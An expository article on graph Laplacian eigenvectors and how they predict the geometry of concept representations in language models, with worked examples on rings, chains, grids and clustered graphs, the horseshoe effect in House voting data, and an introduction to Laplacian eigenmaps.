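# Laplacian eigenvectors of concept graphs as a prediction of embedding geometry

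## Graphs, Laplacians and the prediction

The Laplacian of a graph is a matrix that measures how much a set of values changes between neighbouring nodes. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values on the graph that can be ordered from smooth to jagged. Researchers in several fields use the smoothest ones to predict how a learning system will arrange related concepts in its internal space.

The days of the week can be drawn as a simple graph, a ring of seven dots with each day joined to the next and Sunday joined to Monday. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that gives a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found two-dimensional slices of that space in the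 language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B where the seven days lie in order around a circle. The training objective doesn't specify a circle, but the two smoothest non-constant patterns on a ring are exactly the two coordinates of a circle, so anyone with the graph could have predicted the shape. The same reasoning predicts an arc for a chain of concepts and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, for a grid that wraps around in both directions.

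### From a graph to its Laplacian

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a concept graph, the nodes are concepts, and each edge has a non-negative weight that measures how strongly its two concepts are related. The weight could be how often two words occur close together, or how often one follows the other. The second relation has a direction, which is lost in the standard theory because the weight from $i$ to $j$ has to equal the weight from $j$ to $i$.

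Four matrices describe such a graph, each with one row and one column per node.

- The adjacency matrix $A$ holds the weights. $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge.
- The degree matrix $D$ is diagonal and holds each node's degree, its total edge weight $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$.
- The graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$.
- The random-walk matrix is $P = D^{-1}A$. Its entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a walker at node $i$ steps next to node $j$, if the walker picks edges in proportion to their weights.

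On the weekday ring with all weights equal to 1, every day has degree 2. Tuesday's row of $L$ has 2 under Tuesday, −1 under Monday and Wednesday, and 0 elsewhere. Tuesday's row of $P$ has ½ under Monday and Wednesday, and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose each node $i$ has a number $f_i$, and $f$ is the vector of these numbers. Multiplying $f$ by $L$ replaces each $f_i$ with $\sum_j A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)$, the weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours' numbers. This usually changes the pattern of values across the nodes. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector $v$ whose pattern stays the same up to scale, so that $Lv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

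Three days in a line, Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday, are enough to see this by hand:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

$L$ maps the pattern $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(1, -1, 0)$, which is not a multiple of the original, so $(1, 0, 0)$ is not an eigenvector. It maps $(1, 0, -1)$ to itself, so that pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. It maps $(1, -2, 1)$ to $(3, -6, 3)$, which gives eigenvalue 3, and $(1, 1, 1)$ to zero, which gives eigenvalue 0. Because $L$ is symmetric, a graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and every pattern on the graph is a weighted sum of them.

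### Why a small eigenvalue means a smooth pattern

In the three-day example, the pattern with eigenvalue 1 falls steadily along the line and the pattern with eigenvalue 3 zigzags. An identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, lists as the first property of the Laplacian shows that this holds on every graph. Start by writing out the product $f^\top L f$, a single number:

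$$f^\top L f = \sum_i d_i f_i^2 - \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} f_i f_j .$$

Since $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, the first sum equals $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} f_i^2$. The weights are symmetric, so it also equals $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} f_j^2$. Taking half of each version gives

$$f^\top L f = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2 - 2 f_i f_j) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 .$$

The double sum counts each edge twice, once from each end, and the factor of one half corrects for this. So $f^\top L f$ is the sum over edges of the edge weight times the squared difference between the values of $f$ at the edge's two endpoints.

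This sum is the Dirichlet energy of the pattern. If the days on the ring have the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 from Monday to Sunday, neighbouring days differ by at most one and the energy is 6. The same values in the order 0, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 give an energy of 26.

Doubling a pattern quadruples its energy, so we compare only patterns of equal length. For an eigenvector of length 1, $v^\top L v = \lambda v^\top v = \lambda$, so its energy equals its eigenvalue. We number the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ from the smallest eigenvalue up. Then $v_1$ has the least energy of any unit pattern, $v_2$ has the least among unit patterns at right angles to $v_1$, and so on. The eigenvectors early in this order are called low-frequency, by analogy with the slow vibrations of a string.

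### The constant pattern

The first eigenvector in the list is constant. If every node has the same value, no edge has a difference across it and the energy is zero, so the constant vector is always an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue 0. It gives every concept the same coordinate and therefore carries no information about which concepts are related.

If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of edges joins any two nodes, only constant vectors have zero energy. A graph in several separate pieces has one independent zero-energy vector per piece, and together these vectors record only which piece each node belongs to. The first informative eigenvector of a connected graph is therefore $v_2$, the Fiedler vector. The spectral embedding of the graph places node $i$ at the point whose coordinates are the $i$-th entries of $v_2$ and $v_3$, or of a few more eigenvectors.

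People who analyse the vectors of a learning system usually remove the constant part too. They start with mean-centring, which subtracts the average of all the concept vectors from each one, so that every coordinate sums to zero over the concepts. This does not change the other eigenvectors of $L$, because they are at right angles to the constant vector and their entries already sum to zero.

### The hypothesis

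Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ concepts, the row being the system's mean-centred vector for that concept. The first principal component (PC) of $X$ is the direction along which the $n$ points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A concept's score on a PC is its coordinate in that direction. The scores of all the concepts on one PC make a list of $n$ numbers, one per node of the concept graph, so they can go side by side with an eigenvector of $L$. The hypothesis is this:

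> For some small number $r$, the scores of the concepts on the first $r$ PCs are proportional to the eigenvectors $v_2, \dots, v_{r+1}$ of the Laplacian of their concept graph.

An eigenvector with its sign flipped is still an eigenvector, so a mirror image of the predicted geometry also counts as a match. When two eigenvalues are equal (degenerate), rotating their eigenvectors within the plane they span gives equally valid eigenvectors, so only the planes can be compared. In the weekday ring, for example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ have the same eigenvalue, so Monday can sit anywhere on the circle.

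Why would a learning system's vectors do this? One route goes through energy. The Dirichlet energy of a set of vectors is the sum over edges of edge weight times squared distance between the vectors at the two ends, and it is low when related concepts lie close together. It is lowest of all when every concept has the same vector, so some constraint has to keep the points apart. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (the title stands for "in-context learning of representations"), proved what follows under one such constraint. They required the vectors to have at least a given amount of spread in each of several independent directions, with a different minimum for each. The total energy then splits into one term per direction, the squared spread times the energy of the pattern in that direction. The cheapest arrangement gives the largest spread to the smoothest pattern, the next largest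 to the next smoothest, and so down the list. The constant pattern takes the largest share, mean-centring deletes it, and the first two PCs are $v_2$ and $v_3$. (Park and colleagues count each edge twice in their energy, which doubles it and changes none of the minimisers.)

The theorem, though, shows only what low energy implies if something holds the spread fixed. Experiments are needed to determine whether any real system lowers this energy.

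In practice, the predicted geometry may not appear in exactly the first $r$ PCs, because concept vectors also vary for reasons unrelated to the graph. Engels and colleagues usually saw their circles best in the second and third PCs, because the first tracked how intensely the model represented the concept.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Anyone who wants to test the statement has to settle which graph, which matrix and what weighting of the eigenvectors it refers to.

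**The graph.** For words, a natural source of edges is co-occurrence, how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the probability $P_{ij}$ of seeing words $i$ and $j$ together and the probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$ of seeing each at all (these are not entries of the random-walk matrix), and use

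$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

An entry of $M^\star$ is positive if the pair appears together more often than chance and negative if less often. $M^\star$ takes the place of $A$ here, so the patterns of interest are those with the largest eigenvalues. It isn't strictly an adjacency matrix, because its negative weights can make energies negative. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) subtract the row and column means from the same matrix, which removes the constant pattern from the statistics just as mean-centring removes it from the vectors.

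The choice of edges depends on the system. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to memorise a list of edges, so the graph is the training data. For an image model, an edge can join two altered views of the same photograph. For an animal or a person moving through a series of states, the edges can be the transitions from one state to the next. Edges can also be relations stated in a dictionary, such as "a robin is a bird".

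The choice of graph matters because the same concepts can belong to several graphs. Park and colleagues gave a language model a prompt that placed the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order. The calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. A researcher who looked only for the prompt's graph, and only in the first two components, would have concluded that the prediction had failed.

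Von Luxburg warns that the literature has no single convention for which matrix is called the graph Laplacian. Besides $L$, there are two forms that correct for degree, $L_{\mathrm{rw}} = I - P$ and $L_{\mathrm{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ has the same eigenvectors as $P$, with the eigenvalues in reverse order.

If every node has the same degree $d$, as in the weekday ring, then $A$, $L$ and $P$ have the same eigenvectors. In this case $L = dI - A$ and $P = A/d$, so an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ has eigenvalue $d - \mu$ for $L$ and $\mu/d$ for $P$. Large eigenvalues of $A$ and $P$ therefore correspond to small eigenvalues of $L$. *A brief introduction to Spectral Graph Theory* (2016) calls the choice between $A$ and $L$ on such graphs "mostly a matter of convenience".

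A chain isn't regular, since its end nodes have only one neighbour. For a chain running from Monday to Thursday, the first informative eigenvector of each matrix can be scaled so that Monday is at 1 and Thursday at −1. Tuesday is then at 0.41 for $L$, 0.50 for $P$ and 0.62 for $A$, with Wednesday at the matching negative value. All three eigenvectors keep the days in order and differ only in spacing. The top eigenvector of $A$ also isn't constant on this chain. It is larger on the two middle days, so mean-centring doesn't remove it completely, and what remains separates well-connected nodes from poorly connected ones.

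Four nodes with degrees of 1 and 2 are a mild case of uneven degrees. Lutzeyer and Walden (2017), in *Comparing Graph Spectra of Adjacency and Laplacian Matrices*, proved that the eigenvalues of $A$, once reversed and suitably shifted, differ from those of $L$ by at most half the gap between the largest and smallest degrees. When that gap is large, the bound allows the eigenvalues to differ a lot. The paper also showed that the choice of matrix can change the groups found by spectral clustering, which groups nodes by their eigenvector entries. Graphs made from text have very uneven degrees unless someone corrects for word frequency, so the choice matters for language. $M^\star$ makes such a correction through its comparison with chance.

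A spectral embedding uses the entries of the eigenvectors without rescaling them. Most learning methods scale each eigenvector according to its eigenvalue, by a rule called the spectral filter. In the theory that Karkada and colleagues use for word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, learned from co-occurrence), each eigenvector of $M^\star$ is multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The filter determines how wide the circle is, how many other patterns are visible on top of it, and which pattern comes first. If a method gave the most weight to a middle range of frequencies, its leading PCs would not be the smoothest patterns, even though each would still be an eigenvector.

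In the word-embedding theory, the derivation fixes all three choices in advance. In other cases the researcher makes them, and a match found after trying several graphs and matrices is weaker evidence than a match with a graph specified beforehand.

### Match, cause and use

Even if the weekdays do lie on a circle, that shows less than it seems to, so it helps to ask three separate questions about every system.

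Measuring how well the geometry matches the eigenvectors requires a baseline, because a few points in a few dimensions will partly line up with almost any prediction. When Storan and colleagues compared word embeddings of the twelve months with the predicted circles, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.96, but shuffling the month labels still gave 0.35. The prediction can also be tested on graphs without rings. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) covers tree-shaped families of concepts in the language model Gemma 2B. The concepts' vectors aligned with the co-occurrence prediction substantially better than a shuffled baseline did.

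Quite different processes can produce embeddings that match the Laplacian eigenvectors. A word-embedding method does so by compressing a table of co-occurrences. Park and colleagues conjecture that a language model lowers the Dirichlet energy as it processes a prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found embeddings that reflect the whole graph in networks trained only on single edges, although those networks could have stored the edges in a lookup table. They tested and rejected several explanations, including limited capacity and how easily training finds each solution. They trace the geometry in a much simpler two-layer model to a bias towards the leading eigenvectors, but leave the cause open for full-size sequence models.

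A visible circle in a model's representations might play no part in what the model does next. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Showing that a model uses the geometry requires changing a concept's position in the plane, without changing the prompt, and checking whether the output changes to match. Park and colleagues did this with graphs given in the prompt, replacing one node's first two principal component scores with those of another node. The model's next guess was then a neighbour of the new position far more often than without the change, though not always. They conclude that the two components have some causal role but don't explain the whole behaviour.

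## The shapes given by rings, chains, grids and clustered graphs

Finding the eigenvectors of most graphs requires a computer. Rings, chains and grids can be solved by hand, and their eigenvectors are waves. Clustered graphs take a little more work. In each case, the solution gives the exact proportions of the predicted shape, which allows a stricter test than checking whether an embedding looks roughly like a circle.

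### The ring

Number the nodes of a ring from 1 to $n$ and give every edge a weight of 1. The Laplacian replaces the value at each node with twice that value minus the values at its two neighbours. Now try a wave that completes $k$ full cycles on its way round the ring, $f_j = \cos(j\theta)$ with $\theta = 2\pi k/n$. The values at the two neighbours of node $j$ add up to

$$\cos((j-1)\theta) + \cos((j+1)\theta) = 2\cos\theta\,\cos(j\theta),$$

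so the Laplacian turns $\cos(j\theta)$ into $(2 - 2\cos\theta)\cos(j\theta)$. The wave keeps its shape and is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi k/n).$$

*The Discrete Cosine Transform* (Strang, 1999) shows that the sine wave $\sin(j\theta)$ has the same eigenvalue as the cosine. When $k = 0$, the cosine is constant. For every other $k$ below $n/2$, the sine and cosine form a degenerate pair, and any mixture of the two is a wave with the same number of cycles, shifted around the ring.

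The pair with $k = 1$ gives the circle. It puts node $j$ at $(\cos(2\pi j/n), \sin(2\pi j/n))$, so the nodes are equally spaced around the circle in order. Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, recommends using a drawing to see that these two patterns are eigenvectors. When the ring is drawn as a regular polygon, the midpoint between a node's two neighbours lies on the line from the centre to that node, at the same fraction of the way out for every node, so applying the Laplacian only rescales the drawing.

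A week has seven nodes, so it has the constant pattern and three pairs.

| Full waves round the week ($k$) | Eigenvalue (twice) | Angle from one day to the next | Order of the days round the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 | 51° | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 2.445 | 103° | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 3.802 | 154° | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

All three pairs use the same seven points on a circle and differ only in which day goes where. Connecting consecutive days gives a heptagon for $k = 1$ and seven-pointed stars for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. Finding the weekdays on a circle is therefore weak evidence until someone checks their order.

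The star orders matter for the experiment in which Park and colleagues found a shuffled ring of weekdays in the components just after the calendar ring. If the shuffled ring had advanced three days at each step, its smoothest pair would have been identical to the calendar ring's $k = 2$ pair, and a model unaffected by the prompt could have shown the same circle. A ring with steps of two days has the same problem with $k = 3$. An irregular shuffle avoids an exact coincidence, but it is still useful to compare the result with the model's representations before it reads the prompt.

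The days can still form a circle when edges also connect non-adjacent days. Karkada and colleagues proved that if the strength of the relation between two words on a ring depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors are the same waves whatever the form of that dependence, and only the eigenvalues change. For example, adding edges of weight ½ between days that are two apart changes the eigenvalues of the three pairs to 1.976, 4.346 and 4.178. The pair with $k = 1$ still comes first, but the two pairs that give stars have swapped places.

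The days are unlikely to be used in identical ways in real text, and unequal edge weights give the two eigenvectors in a pair different eigenvalues. Suppose the edge between Sunday and Monday has half the weight of the others. One eigenvector in the first pair has equal values on Sunday and Monday, so the weight of that edge does not affect its energy, and its eigenvalue stays at 0.753. The other has opposite values on those two days, and its eigenvalue falls to 0.586. The days still form a loop, but with a wider gap between Sunday and Monday. With both eigenvectors scaled to length 1, Sunday and Monday are 0.71 apart, while the other neighbouring days are between 0.39 and 0.48 apart. In the even ring, all neighbouring days are 0.46 apart.

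If the edge between Sunday and Monday disappears entirely, the lower eigenvalue drops to 0.198, and the ring has become a chain.

### The chain and why it bends

The calculation for the ring fails at the two ends of a chain, where a node has only one neighbour. Strang gets round this with an imaginary extra node beyond each end that has the same value as the end node. There is no difference across the imaginary edge, so it adds nothing, and the end nodes now obey the same rule as all the others. A wave fits the chain if it is symmetric about the point half a step beyond each end. The waves that do this are

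$$f_j = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (j - \tfrac12)}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = 2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n-1.$$

Here $k$ counts half waves. The slowest pattern goes from a high at one end to a low at the other, which is impossible on a ring because its ends meet. Spielman obtains the same eigenvalues by folding a ring of $2n$ nodes flat, so that its nodes coincide in pairs.

For a chain from Monday to Sunday, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.198, 0.753, 1.555, 2.445, 3.247 and 3.802. The second, fourth and sixth are also eigenvalues of the ring, and their eigenvectors on the chain have the same value on Monday and Sunday. No two of the chain's eigenvalues are equal, so each unit-length eigenvector is fixed except for its sign, and a researcher can compare PCs with eigenvectors one by one.

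The first two informative patterns have these values:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (eigenvalue 0.198) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |
| $y$ (eigenvalue 0.753) | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.62 | −1 | −0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The $y$ pattern has exactly twice the frequency of the $x$ pattern. Since $\cos 2\varphi = 2\cos^2\varphi - 1$ for any angle $\varphi$, every day satisfies

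$$y = 2x^2 - 1 .$$

This is a parabola with Thursday at its lowest point, so the chain is drawn as an arc rather than a straight line. The $x$ coordinate alone keeps the days in order but spaces them unevenly. Monday and Tuesday are 0.19 apart, and Wednesday and Thursday are 0.43 apart.

The next pattern is $4x^3 - 3x$, and each one after it is a polynomial in $x$ of one degree higher. In three dimensions the arc twists, and each further dimension adds a faster oscillation along its length. Karkada and colleagues identify these oscillations with the "ripples" that other researchers had seen in language models' representations of continuous sequences, such as years. The depth of the arc and the size of the ripples depend on the spectral filter, which usually shrinks fast oscillations more than slow ones.

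### The horseshoe effect

Statisticians had been finding this arc in data for decades and called it the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace its discovery to David Kendall's work on putting archaeological finds in order of date. They studied the effect in 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives. They used 669 roll calls and the 401 members who had voted in at least 90% of them, and the distance between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed.

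They then applied multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map by centring the table and using the leading eigenvectors as coordinates. Distances between members who vote alike are the most informative, so they replaced each distance $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$, which is close to $d$ when $d$ is small and levels off when it is large. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves only the $e^{-d}$ part, which can be read as an adjacency matrix in which heavy edges join members with similar records. Its leading eigenvectors are therefore smooth patterns on a graph of legislators.

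The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain a single horseshoe, Diaconis and colleagues took $n$ legislators evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1, with no other differences between them. The method would recover the straight line from the exact distances, but it can't from the levelled-off ones. Members at the two ends have a dissimilarity of 0.63, and each has a dissimilarity of 0.39 from the member in the middle. On a straight line, the ends would then be about 0.79 apart, so the line has to bend to bring them closer together.

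The model has only one variable, position on the line, and the second coordinate is a function of it, so the bend doesn't indicate a second variable. The second coordinate separates the middle of the line from both ends. An analyst who didn't know this might call the second axis "moderates against extremists" and treat it as a separate dimension of politics. Ecologists could make the same mistake. Diaconis and colleagues cite a survey of ecological factors in Belgium where a single gradient that closely followed altitude produced a pronounced horseshoe.

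They also dispute the common claim that the second eigenvector is a quadratic function of the first. This is true for the chain above, but not in their model. If $u$ is a member's position measured from the centre, running from −½ to ½, their two leading eigenvectors are approximately $\sin(3.67u)$ and $\cos(6.39u)$. The second frequency is less than twice the first. The sine also peaks at $u = 0.43$, before the end of the line, and then falls, so the tips of the horseshoe curl inwards. Near the tips, one value of the first coordinate corresponds to two values of the second. This fits the voting map, where the most extreme members lie slightly inside the tips.

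The difference comes from the weights. A chain has edges only between neighbours, while in the voting model every pair of members has some similarity. This would not change the eigenvectors on a ring, but a chain has ends, and nodes near an end have fewer others close to them. The change is modest. As the number of nodes grows, the corresponding eigenvectors of the plain chain approach $\sin(\pi u)$ and $-\cos(2\pi u)$, with frequencies 3.14 and 6.28. Strang notes that the chain's cosines were first derived for signal compression, as approximations to the eigenvectors of a matrix of the same exponential kind.

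A real second variable would scatter the points away from the curve, or separate points that one ordering should put together. The House data contain an example of the second effect. Americans for Democratic Action, a campaign group, rated members on 20 selected votes, and its ratings mostly agreed with the order along the horseshoes. But the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht both scored 15%, while they ranked 248th and 373rd out of 401 on the map. Each had taken the liberal side three times, but never on the same vote as the other. So a member's place on the curve reflects whom that member votes with, which is related to ideology but not the same.

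### Open grids

A grid is a product of two chains. Each node has a column $a$ and a row $b$, and its edges lead to the next node along in either direction. Spielman proves a rule that covers all such products. If $x$ is an eigenvector of the horizontal chain with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $y$ is an eigenvector of the vertical chain with eigenvalue $\mu$, then

$$z(a,b) = x(a)\,y(b)$$

is an eigenvector of the grid with eigenvalue $\lambda + \mu$. The proof splits the Laplacian into horizontal and vertical differences. Along a row $y(b)$ doesn't change, so the horizontal differences add up to $\lambda\, x(a)\,y(b)$. Along a column $x(a)$ doesn't change, and the vertical differences add up to $\mu\, x(a)\,y(b)$. Eigenvalues add and eigenvectors multiply.

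A chain of four nodes has eigenvalues 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a 4 × 4 grid is therefore 0.586 + 0, and it occurs twice, once for the slow wave across the columns and once for the slow wave down the rows. These two patterns place each node at

$$\left(\cos\frac{\pi(a-\frac12)}{4},\ \cos\frac{\pi(b-\frac12)}{4}\right).$$

The result is a flat sheet with the nodes correctly arranged but unevenly spaced. The columns lie at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is 0.77 wide and the outer gaps are 0.54. An open grid is compressed at its edges for the same reason a chain is at its ends. Because the two patterns are degenerate, the sheet can also appear rotated by any angle, for instance standing on one corner.

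Park and colleagues also observed that after a language model had read a long random walk on a 4 × 4 grid, its representations formed a grid that was wide in the middle and narrow at the edges. They attributed this to frequency, because a random walk visits the inner nodes more often than the outer ones. The inner nodes have four neighbours and the corners have two, so in the long run the walk visits an inner node twice as often as a corner. But the eigenvectors predict an inner gap 1.41 times as wide as the outer ones without taking frequency into account. Both causes may contribute. A prompt that mentioned every node equally often would help to separate them, because the compression at the edges due to the eigenvectors would remain.

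The sheet is flat only in its first two dimensions. The next pattern is the product of the two slow waves, with eigenvalue 0.586 + 0.586 = 1.172. It raises two opposite corners and lowers the other two, which bends the sheet into a saddle. The next two patterns, one for each direction, have eigenvalue 2. Each bends the sheet into an arc, as the second pattern of a chain does, and their sum bends it into a bowl. Strang points out that the JPEG format transforms each 8 × 8 block of an image into the same kind of products.

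Places on a map form an irregular version of an open grid. Karkada and colleagues computed the patterns for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that how often two states co-occur depends only on the distance between their centres. The states aren't evenly spaced, so the patterns weren't exact waves, but the leading ones varied slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, text-embedding models and a language model. The researchers describe representations of maps in general as curved sheets, the shape that a grid's later patterns would produce.

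A long, thin grid is more complicated than a square one because several eigenvectors that vary along its length come before the first that varies across its width.

### Grids that wrap round

If the rows and columns both wrap around, the grid is a product of two rings, and the smoothest patterns place it on a torus in four dimensions. People often call this shape a doughnut, which has the right type of surface but is misleading because a doughnut sits in three dimensions.

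The product rule shows why. On a wrapped grid of 7 × 7 nodes, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.753, and it now occurs four times, for a sine and a cosine in each direction. Let $\alpha = 2\pi a/7$ and $\beta = 2\pi b/7$ be a node's angles round the two rings. Its coordinates are

$$(\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha,\ \cos\beta,\ \sin\beta).$$

The first two coordinates trace one circle and the last two trace another at right angles to it. Every node is at the same distance, $\sqrt2$, from the centre, which fits a grid whose nodes all have equivalent positions. On an ordinary doughnut the positions would not be equivalent, since some nodes would lie on the outer rim and others around the hole.

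Plots in two or three dimensions can therefore mislead. Because all four eigenvalues are equal, the first few PCs can be any directions in the four-dimensional space. If the first two are $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, all 49 nodes fall on seven points of a circle. Plotting $\cos\alpha$ and $\cos\beta$ gives a filled square, and adding $\sin\alpha$ gives a hollow cylinder on which most points hold two nodes. All three plots are consistent with the prediction, although none looks like a doughnut.

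Nor would a clear doughnut in three PCs be an exact match. If its tube has radius $r$ and runs at a distance $R$ from the centre, one of its coordinates is

$$(R + r\cos\beta)\cos\alpha = R\cos\alpha + r\cos\alpha\cos\beta .$$

The last term is a product of two waves, and its eigenvalue is 1.506, twice that of the smoothest patterns. So a three-dimensional doughnut mixes faster patterns with slow ones.

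Rings of different lengths are easier to tell apart. For example, suppose each of 84 concepts such as "a Tuesday in March" is joined to the same weekday in adjacent months and to the adjacent weekdays in the same month. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.268 for the ring of twelve months and 0.753 for the ring of weekdays. If smoother patterns have more spread, the months form a circle in the first two PCs and the weekdays form one in the third and fourth.

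Karkada and colleagues state their result for wrapped grids of any dimension, where the eigenvectors again come in pairs of a sine and a cosine.

### Clustered graphs

Many sets of concepts fall into groups, such as animals and tools, and have no natural order. The simplest model of this is two triangles joined by one edge. Each triangle has one node attached to the joining edge and two outer nodes.

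The smoothest informative pattern gives the two triangles opposite signs. Let the outer nodes of one triangle have the value $p$ and its joined node the value $q$, with $-p$ and $-q$ in the other triangle. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, an outer node requires

$$2p - p - q = \lambda p, \quad\text{so}\quad q = (1-\lambda)p .$$

The joined node has three neighbours, two with value $p$ and one with value $-q$, so it requires $3q - 2p + q = \lambda q$. Substituting for $q$ gives

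$$\lambda^2 - 5\lambda + 2 = 0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{5 - \sqrt{17}}{2} \approx 0.438 .$$

With $p = 1$, the values are 1, 1 and 0.56 in one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.56 in the other. The sign shows which triangle a node is in, and the joined nodes, at 0.56 and −0.56, are the closest pair across the two triangles.

The full set of eigenvalues is 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3 and 4.562. A chain of six nodes also has a small first value, 0.268, but its next value is 1, with no comparable jump. Small eigenvalues show that a graph has a bottleneck or is long and thin, as Wildstrom (2003) explains in *MATH 262B Notes*, from a graph theory course. The jump after 0.438 marks the triangles as two clusters and means that only one dimension of the embedding is reliable. The three patterns at eigenvalue 3 are degenerate, so a second axis in a plot would be an arbitrary mixture of them.

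There is no smooth pattern within a tight cluster. Spielman shows that if all $n$ nodes of a graph are joined with weight 1, every non-zero eigenvalue equals $n$. For six nodes that is 6, whereas the smallest non-zero eigenvalue for the two triangles is 0.438. All patterns that sum to zero and have the same norm then have the same energy, so the prediction gives no preferred axis.

Weakening the link between clusters makes each cluster shrink towards a point. If the edge between the triangles has a weight of 0.1, the same calculation gives an eigenvalue of 0.064 and values of 1, 1 and 0.94, so almost all the difference is between the triangles.

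The argument for any number of clusters starts with the weak links removed, which leaves $k$ separate pieces and therefore $k$ zero-energy patterns. Now put the links back. A theorem in the appendix of Diaconis and colleagues limits how far this can move the eigenvectors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian of the weak links alone, and let $s$ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the separated clusters, which is large when every cluster is tightly connected. If $\varepsilon$ is less than half of $s$, each of the first $k$ eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, lies within

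$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s - \varepsilon}$$

of a pattern that is constant on every cluster. For the triangles with a link of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 3, so the limit is 0.07. The actual distance is 0.03.

One of the $k$ eigenvectors is constant, which leaves $k - 1$ informative coordinates. In these coordinates, each of the $k$ clusters collapses almost to its own point. Differences within a cluster appear only in later eigenvectors.

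The weak links between clusters determine where the $k$ points lie. Only these links contribute energy to a pattern that is constant on each cluster, so clusters of equal size behave like single nodes of a smaller graph. Three clusters linked in a row give three points on an arc, as a chain of three days would. Three clusters with equal links between every pair give an equilateral triangle.

The votes in the House combine clusters with chains. Diaconis and colleagues modelled each party as a line of members and set the dissimilarity between members of different parties to the maximum. The leading pattern, with an eigenvalue of about 0.37, is positive for one party and negative for the other. For a similarity matrix, smooth patterns have large eigenvalues. The next two patterns share an eigenvalue of about 0.069, and each orders the members of one party and is zero for the other. Plotted together,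 the three patterns give the twin horseshoes.

In the real data the three eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The last two are nearly equal, as the model predicts, but the first is 17 times the second, compared with about 5 times in the model. One likely reason is that the model spreads each party too widely, since in the model the two most distant members of a party disagree on every vote.

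## Laplacian eigenmaps, diffusion maps and spectral clustering

Data analysts often compute eigenvectors on purpose, as Diaconis and colleagues did with the House votes. Several standard methods turn a table of measurements into a graph, then use the graph's smoothest eigenvectors as coordinates or to divide the data into groups.

### Laplacian eigenmaps

Suppose a camera moves around an object and takes photographs of 100 × 100 pixels. Each photograph is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, but the photographs differ only in the camera's position, so the points lie on a surface with only as many dimensions as the camera has ways to move. A surface that looks flat in any small enough patch is called a manifold. In *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation*, Belkin and Niyogi (2003) proposed a three-step method for finding coordinates on the manifold from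 the points alone.

1. Join nearby points with edges. The analyst can join all pairs within a fixed radius, or join each point to its nearest neighbours, for example the closest 14. A fixed radius often leaves the graph in several pieces.
2. Weight the edges. Points $x_i$ and $x_j$ that share an edge get the weight $A_{ij} = e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This is the heat-kernel weight. A simpler version gives every edge a weight of 1.
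3. Solve $Lf = \lambda D f$, discard the constant solution, and use the next few solutions as coordinates.

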